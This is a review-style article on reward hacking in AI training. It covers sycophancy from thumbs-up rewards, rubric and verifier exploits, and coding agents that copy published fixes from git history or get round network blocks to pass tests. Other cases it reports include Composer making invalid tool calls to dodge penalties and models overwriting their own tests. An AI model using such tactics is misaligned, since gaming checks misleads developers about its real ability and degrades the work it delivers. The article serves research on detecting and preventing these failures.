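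OpenAI's checks before the release also missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of them measured flattery. It had also tried the model on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. But one of the measures in such trials was the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that the model had been trained on, which makes them poor at catching a model that has learned to win approval. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI overruled them because the numbers were positive. Afterwards it added tests for flattery and decided that behaviour problems could block a release, even on qualitative evidence alone.

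The second case did much less harm. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures often in their answers. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. The company noticed in November but was not alarmed, and by GPT-5.4 the models were mentioning these creatures much more often.

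The cause was a reward for the "Nerdy" personality, one of several styles users could choose. The reward was meant to encourage playful language, and mentioning a goblin was an easy way to sound playful. The Nerdy style accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward scored the answers with creature words higher.

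The habit also spread to answers in other styles, which the Nerdy reward never scored. OpenAI suggests a feedback loop in which the reward made goblins more common in the model's rollouts, some of those rollouts became examples for later training, and the next model learned the habit by imitation. In March 2026 the company retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so OpenAI had to instruct the model to avoid goblins in its coding tool, Codex. A few goblins do little harm to capability, but the effects of a bad reward can evidently last a model generation after the reward is removed, and a subtler fault might have taken longer to find.

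The third case is Cursor, which trains its coding model Composer on the behaviour of live users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it on benchmarks and releases it. AI Beat's *the agent learns to dodge* (March 2026) reports that the training runs on thousands of graphics processors.

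Composer learned at least two ways to exploit its reward signal. The model has to issue a tool call in the right format to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so the model learned to avoid bad rewards by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. The second exploit, which was harder to spot, arose because part of the reward depended on the code edits that Composer made. The model learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Asking is sometimes right, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too much, and the rate of editing fell steeply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

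The training still improved Composer. In a comparison on live users, the share of its edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues argue that hacking is easier to catch with real users than with simulated tasks, because people trying to get something done will complain about a cheat. This is plausible for code, where users soon find out whether an edit works, but less convincing for conversation, since many of the people GPT-4o flattered gave it a thumbs-up.

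The Qwen Team also uses feedback from users but decided against training a reward model on it. In *The Verification Horizon*, the team argues that a growing policy would exploit the gap between such a model and what users want. The team instead had an AI judge read more than 125,000 sessions between software engineers and a coding assistant and label the user's reaction to each response. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of reactions were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive, because satisfied users mostly moved on to the next request.

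The judge also recorded whether each user's reaction was fair, to separate unjustified complaints from real mistakes. The team then trained directly on the labelled sessions and reported gains on five internal benchmarks, including 13.3 percentage points on one. A policy has less opportunity to find new exploits when it trains on a fixed set of old sessions than when it trains against a live reward, but the sessions go out of date as the policy changes.

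### Judging a web page by using it

A web page can run without errors and still look terrible or have buttons that do nothing. Tests can't easily catch these problems, so the Qwen Team built AI judges for training models to write web pages. The first was a static judge, which read the code and looked at screenshots. It worked through a rubric, a checklist averaging about 26 items per task, that covered criteria such as function, layout and visual quality.

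When the team used this judge to rank eight models, its rankings correlated with human rankings at 0.81 to 0.91, depending on the version, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is good by the usual measures, but the judge agreed with people on only 34 to 41% of individual comparisons between two pages. Agreement on individual comparisons matters more for training, because reinforcement learning compares individual attempts. Errors that average out over hundreds of pages can still push the policy in the wrong direction if they are systematic.

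When the team used static judges as the reward, the policy wrote longer and longer styling and script code, which raised its score without improving the pages. The judges could read the code for an animation or a menu but couldn't check that it worked.

The team's second judge operates the page in a browser:

1. A model reads the task and information about the page, and writes a full list of actions, such as clicking, scrolling and filling in a form.
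2. A program carries out these actions in a real browser and records what happens.
3. A judge model looks at frames from the recording, along with the code, and grades them against the rubric.

Having the judge write all the actions at once is a compromise. A judge that chose each action after seeing the result of the last one would work more like a human tester, but it would cost too much to run on every rollout and its mistakes would build up.

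Using the browser-based judge as the reward in reinforcement learning led to higher test scores than using the static judges, and the length of the code stayed stable. *The Verification Horizon* plots this comparison but does not give the size of the gain. It also reports a simpler use of the same judge, in which the model wrote four versions of each page and the team trained it on the versions the judge selected. This raised the model's score in human evaluations from 78 to 84. Both results suggest that a judge is harder to fool when it sees the work in use, though this requires running a browser for every attempt.

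### Hacking a rubric

Rubrics have become a common way to train models on medicine, science and writing. Each prompt has its own list of criteria and weights. An AI judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The reward can be wrong if the judge credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet or if the rubric leaves out something important, even though scoring this way looks more precise than asking for an overall mark.

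In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models checked the judges' decisions. At each checkpoint, the researchers counted how many of the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit all three panel members rejected.

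With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. By the end, most of what the model was learning to get credit for was wrong in the panel's view. With the strong judge, the share didn't rise, staying between 15% and 28%. The two judges made the same kinds of mistake, but the weak one made about seven times as many. Often a judge accepted an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements, or gave credit for a claim that the answer only hinted at.

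Scores also fell on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. Developers still use weak judges because they are much cheaper to run, but in this case 250 steps of training with one made the model worse.

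Using a better judge didn't correct the rubric's flaws. The researchers asked the panel to compare the model's medical answers before and after training with the strong judge. When given the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but without it, the same panel preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

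A possible reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, while less than 9% went to checking that claims were true or that something unwanted was absent. It's much easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways it might mislead or ramble. The model learned to write long answers with many claims, more of which were wrong.

It is unclear which verdict to trust. HealthBench rated the strong-judge model above the untrained one, but about three quarters of HealthBench's weight rewards answers for including things, so it may have the same flaw. The panel without a rubric may have been too hard on long answers. Blind ratings by doctors would be a better test.

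Mahmoud and colleagues also found an easy-to-compute signal for early stopping. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer together as the model learns what rubrics require. In all four main runs, they were closest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. With the weak judge, the training reward could not be used to detect this peak, because it was still at or near its highest when training ended.

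Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, took a more controlled approach by deliberately adding faults to the reward. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on an ordinary AI judge's score, plus a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a certain irrelevant feature. The features were particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the answer itself. They tested each feature on two sets of tasks, instruction following and health questions, and the model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs.

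They also trained the same starting model without any bonus, which gives the paired comparison needed to measure lost capability. The table shows scores on a separate benchmark for each set of tasks and omits the two runs without hacking.

| Training | Instruction following (IFBench) | Health (HealthBench) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| No bonus | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
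| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Bonus for a format | 27.3 | – |
| Bonus for blessings | – | 43.2 |

On instruction following, every run with hacking left the model worse than it started. On health, two of the three runs kept a small part of the normal gain, and the self-praise run ended 6.7 points below the start. These results show that hacking can make a model worse, but they don't measure how much damage it usually does, because the researchers chose the faults, made the bonus large, and used a model far smaller than the ones companies release.

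The faults surfaced at very different times. The model began to exploit blessings at step 68 on health questions, but self-praise only at step 460. Wang and colleagues found that the model was quickest to exploit features that tended to appear in good answers early in training. They attribute this to training reinforcing such features along with the good answers, so that they are already common when the bonus starts to matter. If this holds more widely, a short trial run could miss a fault that spoils a long one. The pattern is tentative because it is based on only six runs.

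Researchers built an AI agent to catch hacks in progress by searching the training logs and comparing early answers with late ones. It found the start of the hacking in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors, which looked at one step at a time, each missed three of the six. A single answer containing self-praise may look harmless, and the change is obvious only when compared with what the model wrote a few hundred steps earlier.

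Other researchers are trying to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of the criteria at each training step, so the rubric keeps changing as the policy trains. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for faults in the rubrics and repairs them before training begins. Developers could combine the two methods, though neither helps with a quality that nobody thought to include in the rubric.

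## What an imperfect checker does to training

Because models learn to exploit learned judges, developers have moved much of their training to rewards that a program can compute. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a verifier compares the model's answer with a known solution or runs its code against tests, so nobody has to grade answers or train a preference model. But verifiers make mistakes too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of these mistakes. Some of the studies found the mistakes nearly harmless, while others found them ruinous.

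### Why DeepSeek avoided reward models

The Chinese company DeepSeek made RLVR popular with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its account of training a reasoning model. On mathematics problems, the model had to give its final answer in a set format, such as inside a box, and a rule compared it with the correct one. On programming problems, the model's code had to pass a set of tests. DeepSeek left neural reward models out of this training because it had seen models hack them in large runs. Retraining the reward models would also have taken more compute and complicated the process.

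The rules worked well. R1-Zero, a version trained using only these rules, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students.

DeepSeek did use preference reward models to train the final R1 model for ordinary conversation. It limited them to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second reinforcement learning stage, because longer training with them could lead to hacking. A plot in an appendix shows the reward rising while the model's performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, falls. Hacking the helpfulness reward therefore appears to have reduced the model's programming skill, although the plot doesn't include a run without the reward model for comparison.

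### One training update

DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which is now common in RLVR. It compares a group of attempts at the same task by giving each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a coding model makes eight attempts at a task. One passes with a correct solution, three pass by a shortcut, and four fail. With four rewards of 1 and four of 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Each passing attempt gets +1, so the three shortcuts together receive three times as much reinforcement as the correct solution. The table compares this with the case in which the verifier rejects the shortcut, where the mean would be 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33.

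| Attempts | Advantage of each if the shortcut passes | Advantage of each if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 honest solution | +1 | +2.65 |
| 3 shortcuts | +1 | −0.38 |
| 4 failures | −1 | −0.38 |

The leaky check reinforces the shortcut and also takes away more than half of the honest solution's reinforcement.

If the shortcut spreads until all eight attempts pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing more from the task, even if it never learned to solve it. *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* describes a similar stall in a run training a small model to write 20-character summaries. The model began filling its whole length limit with random numbers, all eight attempts got the same bad score, and learning stopped less than 1% of the way through the data. This was an ordinary training failure rather than a hack, because the score was bad, but identical scores made the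 advantages zero in both cases.

Training can also stall because a model already succeeds honestly, so a stalled run is weak evidence of a bad checker. In *Procedure without Judgment*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained small models to explain the decisions of an access policy, using a verifier that made no errors. Their best model already earned close to the maximum reward, so its attempts differed too little to learn from, and they had to start reinforcement learning from a weaker one. After 25 steps, the weaker model's accuracy on new cases had risen by 3 points, well within chance.

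When a task is too hard for the model, the only attempt in eight that passes may be a hack, which then gets the full +2.65. *Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a model to write code for graphics processors, reports this problem in early experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, which often copied the reference program it was supposed to improve. The developers switched to a 32-billion-parameter model that could solve more tasks legitimately. It still took some shortcuts, such as optimising only the simple operations and leaving the important ones to an existing library, so they gave zero reward to any answer that called the library's functions.

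### Random and systematic errors

Verifiers also produce false negatives, rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi found that this is the main error made by rules for checking mathematical answers. In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct, and many had simply used a different notation, format or language. Software tests more often make the opposite error and accept wrong programs. The original tests for MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, accept 15.3% of the programs that a much larger test suite rejects, though only about half of the accepted programs that researchers inspected were actually wrong.

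An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. Suppose a verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. A wrong answer then earns 0.2 on average and a correct one earns 0.9, a gap of 0.7 instead of 1. In general, the gap is

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate.

GRPO compares each answer's score with its group's mean, so only this gap matters. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of training, that accuracy rises if J is positive, drifts if J is zero and falls if J is negative. As long as J is positive, random errors mainly slow learning.

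With a limited budget, slower learning still means a worse model. Gupta and Joshi report that in the same study's code generation experiments, clean training reached a score of 20.8. With J at 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

A systematic error depends on something in the answer, such as its format or a particular word, so the policy can learn to trigger or avoid it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error by adding them to a perfect verifier for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. With the perfect verifier, both models improved from about 20% of the sums correct to about 90%.

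Moderate random errors in the verifier delayed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. Systematic false negatives had much the same effect, even when the verifier rejected every answer in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo model repeated English words in a way that kept the language detector from recognizing its answers as English.

Systematic false positives did more damage. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The models had learned the behaviour that usually came with each word. After "Certainly", they mostly did the sum properly, but after "python" they wrote a program and made up its output.

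Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage, the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would get from a perfect verifier. If a trigger is common at the start and its conditional advantage is negative, training collapses. If the conditional advantage is positive, training stalls once nearly every answer contains the trigger and passes. A rare trigger with a negative conditional advantage tends to disappear before it does any harm.

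A verifier's initial error rate is a poor guide to its effect on training. A verifier that accepted answers slightly too high or too low made training plateau. One that accepted errors in only one direction had a lower initial false positive rate but gave worse results, probably because the models learned to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

This also happens with verifiers that nobody has deliberately broken. Gupta and Joshi describe training with an AI judge that tended to approve answers starting with a phrase that sounded like reasoning. By the end, 94% of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:".

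### What a developer can learn from the reward

The reward doesn't distinguish correct answers from hacks that the verifier accepts. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analysed this in an idealised version of training, where the verifier is fixed and accepts every correct answer, and the policy follows the exact gradient of the reward. If p is the chance that the verifier accepts an answer, and q is the share of accepted answers that are hacks, then the chance of a correct answer is p(1 − q). If p rises from 0.6 to 0.8 while q rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the reward goes up by a third, but the share of correct answers falls from 42% to 32%.

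Two forces change q. The first, hack bias, is the hacks' own contribution to the update, which grows with their share of accepted answers, so hacking can reinforce itself. The second, leakage, is the effect on hacks of changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones. These changes may favour hacks even more, but they can also reduce the hacks' share. In one set of simulations, accuracy rose when hacks started at 10% of accepted answers, rose and then fell when they started at 30%, and fell throughout when they started at half.

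Moya and colleagues conclude that no monitor can tell from the training log alone whether some accepted answers are hacks. Suppose the same verifier is used in two cases. In one, every accepted answer is correct, and in the other, some are hacks. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both, so training produces the same answers, probabilities and gradients, and the logs are identical. An adjustment based only on the log also cannot guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers, because an adjustment that helps in one case does harm in another where the hacks and the correct answers have swapped places. This limit also applies to the KL penalty.

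These results concern guarantees that hold whatever the correct answers turn out to be. Real monitors can do better because they use other knowledge. The Qwen Team's monitoring, for example, used knowledge of what suspicious behaviour looks like.

Knowledge can also come from an auditor, who labels some of the accepted answers as correct or wrong. The training procedure then lowers the probability of the wrong ones. Before applying this correction, Moya and colleagues remove any part of it that would change how fast acceptance is growing. Every accepted answer is either correct or a hack, so the probability that the remaining correction takes from hacks goes to correct answers.

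The researchers tested the method on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that had those two right and the rest wrong, so the model could hack the verifier by copying the hint. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% answers that the verifier would reject. They then trained it with GRPO for 20 rounds, using five random seeds.

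Without audits, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When every accepted answer was audited, 97.2% were correct. Auditing a random quarter of them still gave 95.2%.

Auditing a quarter of the answers probably worked so well because the hacks were all alike, so making some of them less likely made the rest less likely too. The theoretical guarantee requires that the audits cover every hack the policy produces and that the correction outweigh the reward's incentive to hack. A kind of hack that the audits never sample may keep becoming more common, and mislabelled audits weaken the correction. The guarantee also assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, but real verifiers often do.

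A simpler remedy is to use a perfect verifier on some training steps. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using one every tenth step mostly eliminated the plateaus, but preventing a collapse required using one every second step. In most cases the models kept producing the trigger but also learned to do the sum correctly.

### Shortcuts that work on many tasks

Under the ideal solution to the KL-penalised objective, an answer's probability changes by a factor that depends only on its reward. An honest pass and a shortcut both earn 1, so training would preserve the starting model's ratio of shortcuts to honest passes. A shortcut that starts out three times as common as the honest solution would stay three times as common.

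Actual training departs from this because a network uses the same parameters for every task. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) showed that accepting a wrong answer on one task makes that answer more likely on other tasks too, while rejecting it makes it less likely. The experiment used 64 multiplication problems, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9, and a network with about 100,000 parameters, small enough that the researchers could compute the probability of every possible answer. The verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each problem. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer without changing the false positive rate.

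With GRPO, the average share of accepted answers that were hacks fell by 10 percentage points when every problem had its own wrong answer, and rose by 66 points when all the problems shared one. Training began to increase hacking rather than reduce it when about a quarter of the problems shared a wrong answer. With another training method, the average increase when all the problems shared one was only 3 points and varied widely between runs, but sharing made hacking worse at every learning rate at which training was stable. Giving each problem its own copy of the network removed the effect.

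This matters for anyone with limited time to repair a verifier. Li and colleagues started from a model with one error shared by all problems and others specific to each problem, then compared two repairs that removed equal numbers of accepted wrong answers. Accuracy reached 98.7% when they fixed the shared error and 90.9% when they fixed the problem-specific ones. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 percentage points. The reward was at least 97% in every case, so it could not be used to tell which repair was better.

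Using a KL penalty as a defence can also reduce accuracy. When errors were specific to one problem, a strong penalty kept the model close to its original mix of honest and hacked answers, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. These results come from a toy network with planted errors, and nobody has yet measured how widely real models' shortcuts are shared across problems.

### Experiments in which bad checkers did little harm

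In some experiments, quite inaccurate rewards made little difference. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on MBPP and randomly reversed the test results for whole groups of attempts. Reversing up to 20% of the groups lowered performance by less than 1 percentage point on average, though with so few runs the true loss at 20% could be nearly 3 points. Reversing 30% lowered it by about 2 points, and reversing 40% lowered it substantially.

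Reversing a whole group turns each advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability f, the average advantage is (1 − 2f)A, so when 20% of groups are reversed, the average keeps the correct sign and 60% of its size. Reversing individual attempts did more harm even at a rate of 10%, because it distorts the comparisons within a group.

Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the model saw a task, so the model had no consistent mistake to learn. They note that this doesn't represent a verifier with lasting blind spots. They also tried replacing the tests with an AI judge that predicted whether the code would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 for the real tests. With the smaller judge, true performance peaked early and then fell while the judge's reward kept rising. These were single runs,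 but they suggest the title's claim holds better for random errors than for real judges.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) provides stronger evidence because it uses the natural gaps in MBPP's tests. Some models trained on the original tests, about three per task, and others on a separate set of about 105 per task. Gupta and Joshi registered their plan in advance and ran each condition five times. They report that the weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on new problems differed by only 0.20 points between the two groups. The false positives didn't grow over 800 steps. An ordinary bug that slips through one task's tests seems to teach the policy little that it can reuse on other tasks.

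The research group EleutherAI tried to get models to reward hack and mostly failed. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems whose verifiers had 26 kinds of deliberate flaw. The problem descriptions hinted at them. Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to exploit the flaws very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. In one run, the flawed verifier's reward grew five times as fast as the gap between it and a secure verifier's reward. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine but buggy solutions that passed weak tests.

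EleutherAI fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on another 13. When asked to hack, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS each found about 35% of the new exploits. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used about 25% of them, but the Qwen model used fewer than 5%. The models were about equally able to hack but differed greatly in how readily they did it, so results from one model family may not apply to another.

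### Gains from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 study by Shao and colleagues, found that even meaningless rewards could raise a model's score. Gupta and Joshi report that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models and made some worse. The Qwen gains largely vanished on the newer 2025 AIME.

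One explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete 54.6% of them from memory, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that training on meaningless rewards activates this memorised material. Shao and colleagues instead thought that clipping, which limits how far one update can change the policy, amplified the model's existing tendency to reason in code.

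Memory may be only part of the explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards with clipping mainly change how varied the model's answers are. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports tests in which the questions were strings of random tokens. Results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a maths problem, and this held for OLMo, Qwen and Llama models. On this account, the prompt brings out abilities the model already has, and some of the random updates happen to reinforce them.

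The dispute is unresolved, but none of these explanations involves the model learning new mathematics from a random reward. A rising score on an old benchmark can mislead developers into thinking a worthless reward is useful.

### Conditions that decide the outcome

Most of these findings are compatible once the type of error is clear. Random errors do limited damage because the policy can't learn to cause them. Systematic false positives do serious damage if the policy finds one, can repeat it, and can use it on many tasks.

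A model's earlier training affects how easily it finds a shortcut. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), the model can overwrite the tests that grade it, so the same trick works on every task. Gupta and Joshi report that two of eight models learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, and that the true performance of these two stopped improving. They also fine-tuned six models on worked examples, 1.2% of which contained hacks. Two of the six models, both Qwen, began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed.

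Qwen models hacked readily in this experiment but barely at all in EleutherAI's, probably because each of EleutherAI's 26 flaws needed its own exploit, so no single trick worked across the whole set. Li and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why the MBPP gaps, which were also specific to individual tasks, were harmless. No one has directly tested either explanation on a large model.

The reward for honesty also has to be large enough. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, consider a model that has to say whether a program is correct. Saying "correct" always earns b points, because tests that miss the bug can't prove the answer wrong. Saying "buggy" earns r points only if the model gives an input that makes the program fail, which it does with probability p. On a buggy program, the honest answer earns more on average when pr is greater than b. One of their coding models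 found such an input 73.5% of the time, so a valid counterexample had to earn more than 1.36 times as much as saying "correct".

None of their runs above this threshold ended in collapse. Just below it, some models recovered because training improved their counterexamples quickly enough. But raising the reward for honesty to about three times the threshold made both coding models call roughly half of the correct programs buggy. The rule also suggests a way to train on a reward that would otherwise cause collapse. On a logic task, the researchers first gave a large reward for honest answers and then cut it below the threshold. The model stayed at least 67% honest, compared with 4 to 15% when it trained on the lower reward from the start.

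The evidence covers a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of verifiers for agents that work with files and tools, so the evidence on training collapse in realistic coding work comes mainly from developers' own runs.

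## Coding agents that find the answer instead of solving the task

Most of the experiments on faulty verifiers used short problems in mathematics or programming. Coding agents do longer jobs. They search through a software project, run commands, edit files and often use the internet. Developers train them largely on bugs that someone has already fixed, and the agent can often still access the published fix. An agent that finds the fix can pass every test without working out the repair itself.

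### How a fixed bug becomes a training task

Most of these tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share software. A programmer who fixes a bug there usually submits a pull request, a set of changes for others to review before it joins the project. Many pull requests link to an issue, which is the original report of the bug, and include new tests alongside the fix. *SWE-Universe* (2026) describes how the Qwen Team turns them into tasks:

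1. A program collects pull requests that link to an issue and contain tests, leaving out any that overlap with benchmarks.
2. It separates the fix from the tests.
3. It returns the project to its state before the fix.
4. An AI agent packages the project so that it runs, and writes a script that runs the tests. The tests must fail on the old code and pass once the fix is in place.

The model in training gets the old code and the issue, and is rewarded if its version passes the tests. The agents that build the tasks can also take shortcuts, such as writing a script that searches the source files for certain text instead of running the code. The Qwen Team therefore has a second model inspect each script while the agent is still working on it.

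The fix remains available because version control software records every change to a project. Copying a project normally copies its whole history up to the day of the copy, which may be years after the bug was fixed. Returning the files to an earlier date doesn't delete the later changes from that history. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that an agent can then recover the real solution from its own environment.

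Zarov and colleagues found this leak in several collections of training tasks. Two of them, SWE-Gym and OpenSWE, contained full histories, including the fixes. The finished code was still on the project's main branch in 519 (about a fifth) of 2,698 coding tasks from MiMo, Xiaomi's family of models.

Inserting new bugs into working code creates tasks with no published fix, but an agent may still be able to recover the original code. The Qwen Team made about 800,000 tasks this way. Zarov and colleagues found that SWE-smith, an earlier collection of this kind, had left each inserted bug as an unsaved change to the project. An agent could find the bug by comparing the files with the last saved version and fix it by restoring that version.

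### A weekend gain at Poolside

In 2026, a training run for Poolside's model Laguna M.1 gained about 20 points over a weekend on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult bug-fixing tasks. Its score of about 64% would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much bigger models. Adams and colleagues were suspicious because the model had not made a similar jump on other benchmarks.

The benchmark's projects still contained a record of later changes, and the agent was searching it for the bug it had been asked to fix. In one rollout, the agent found the change that fixed the bug, wrote that it was "exactly what we need" and displayed the whole change.

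Poolside removed the later history, but agents could still find the same projects on GitHub. Blocking GitHub worked for this family of benchmarks, but the software that sets up the agent and runs the tests also downloads components from there, and an agent may have a good reason to read the code of a library that its project uses. Even with GitHub blocked, agents searched web archives, another code-hosting site and package registries, which store published versions of software. Some of these attempts failed.

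Cutting off the internet altogether wasn't practical either. Some benchmark tasks need it, including one that starts with downloading a video, and Poolside wanted to measure how well agents look things up. It is also sometimes unclear whether a search is cheating. On a graphics task, an agent found a small program for a similar problem on its author's website and drew on it without copying it directly. Programmers often do this, and Adams and colleagues didn't think they could dismiss it as cheating.

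They also tried telling the agent in the prompt not to use online solutions or copy from the project's history. In early tests, this reduced the hacking on a checkpoint that was especially prone to it, but didn't stop it. Adams and colleagues thought the instruction also made it fairer to penalise a model for cheating, because the model had been told what counts as cheating.

They do not report how much of the 20-point gain remained after the repairs, so part of it may have been real. The jump was easy to question because it was large and appeared on only one benchmark. A 3-point gain from the same cause could easily have been mistaken for progress.

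### Shortcuts that appear late in training

Removing the known leaks before training is not enough, because the agent can learn to restore them. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes an example from a coding model with 80 billion parameters, released in February 2026. The Qwen Team had taken the standard precautions, deleting each project's link to its online original, along with the branches (parallel lines of development) and tags (labels, usually for released versions) that could lead to later changes. Later in reinforcement learning, the agent began to restore the deleted link or download the project's history again.

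The Qwen Team kept network access on because agents need it to set up projects, read documentation and install software. It added a rule that blocks any action combining a link to a code repository with a download tool. The agent is told what is prohibited and can continue with the task, so the model can still learn from the rest of the attempt.

After inspecting the model's attempts by hand, the team concluded that this blocker had effectively eliminated the hacking. In the run with the blocker, the average attempt grew from 50 turns (rounds of action and response) to 130. The team took this as a sign that the model was learning to work on longer tasks, which is plausible. But the technical report doesn't include a matching figure for the run without the blocker, so it's unclear how much of the change was due to blocking the shortcuts. Longer attempts also use more compute.

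By June, the same team was reporting new cases in *The Verification Horizon*. It had cleaned the histories in its training environments and blocked network access for tasks that didn't need it, but some agents still retrieved the original fix. One requested it from a GitHub address other than the main site's, which a rule based on known links could miss.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the official SWE-bench environments, which still contained later fixes by mistake. The model tried to look them up. Xiaomi repaired its own environments and repeatedly confirmed that its model wasn't hacking. By October, *MiMo-V2.6* reported that a newer model had tended to hack in early experiments. One agent installed a later release of the software it was supposed to repair and read the corrected code.

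Copied answers can make up a large part of what a model learns from. In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models with 27 billion parameters on a mixture of coding and office tasks. One set of tasks, CodeWorld, asks the agent to build a complete feature. In an early run, agents copied existing code in 12.3% of CodeWorld attempts, but in 42.8% of those that earned a reward. They found the code in leftover build files, duplicate source folders and software caches. The tasks were very hard, and in an initial screening another model failed all eight attempts at 83% of them. Because agents rarely succeeded without copying, copying accounted for much of the behaviour that training reinforced.

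*AuraForge* (2026), which describes a method for training agents to write secure code, reports that agents retrieved an existing implementation in 16% of 5,174 runs and one model did so in up to 40% of its runs. These rates are hard to compare with those in *MACO-RL* because the tasks and the opportunities to cheat were different.

### Training with and without a monitor

None of these cases shows whether a model would have become more capable if it hadn't cheated. The Qwen Team came closest to testing this when it compared Qwen-Turbo with and without a monitor. After removing the known leaks, the team first had an automated reviewer check Qwen-Turbo's attempts at training tasks for suspicious behaviour. Of these attempts, 60.0% passed.

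| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Planning around how the grader works | 8.8% | 56.4% |
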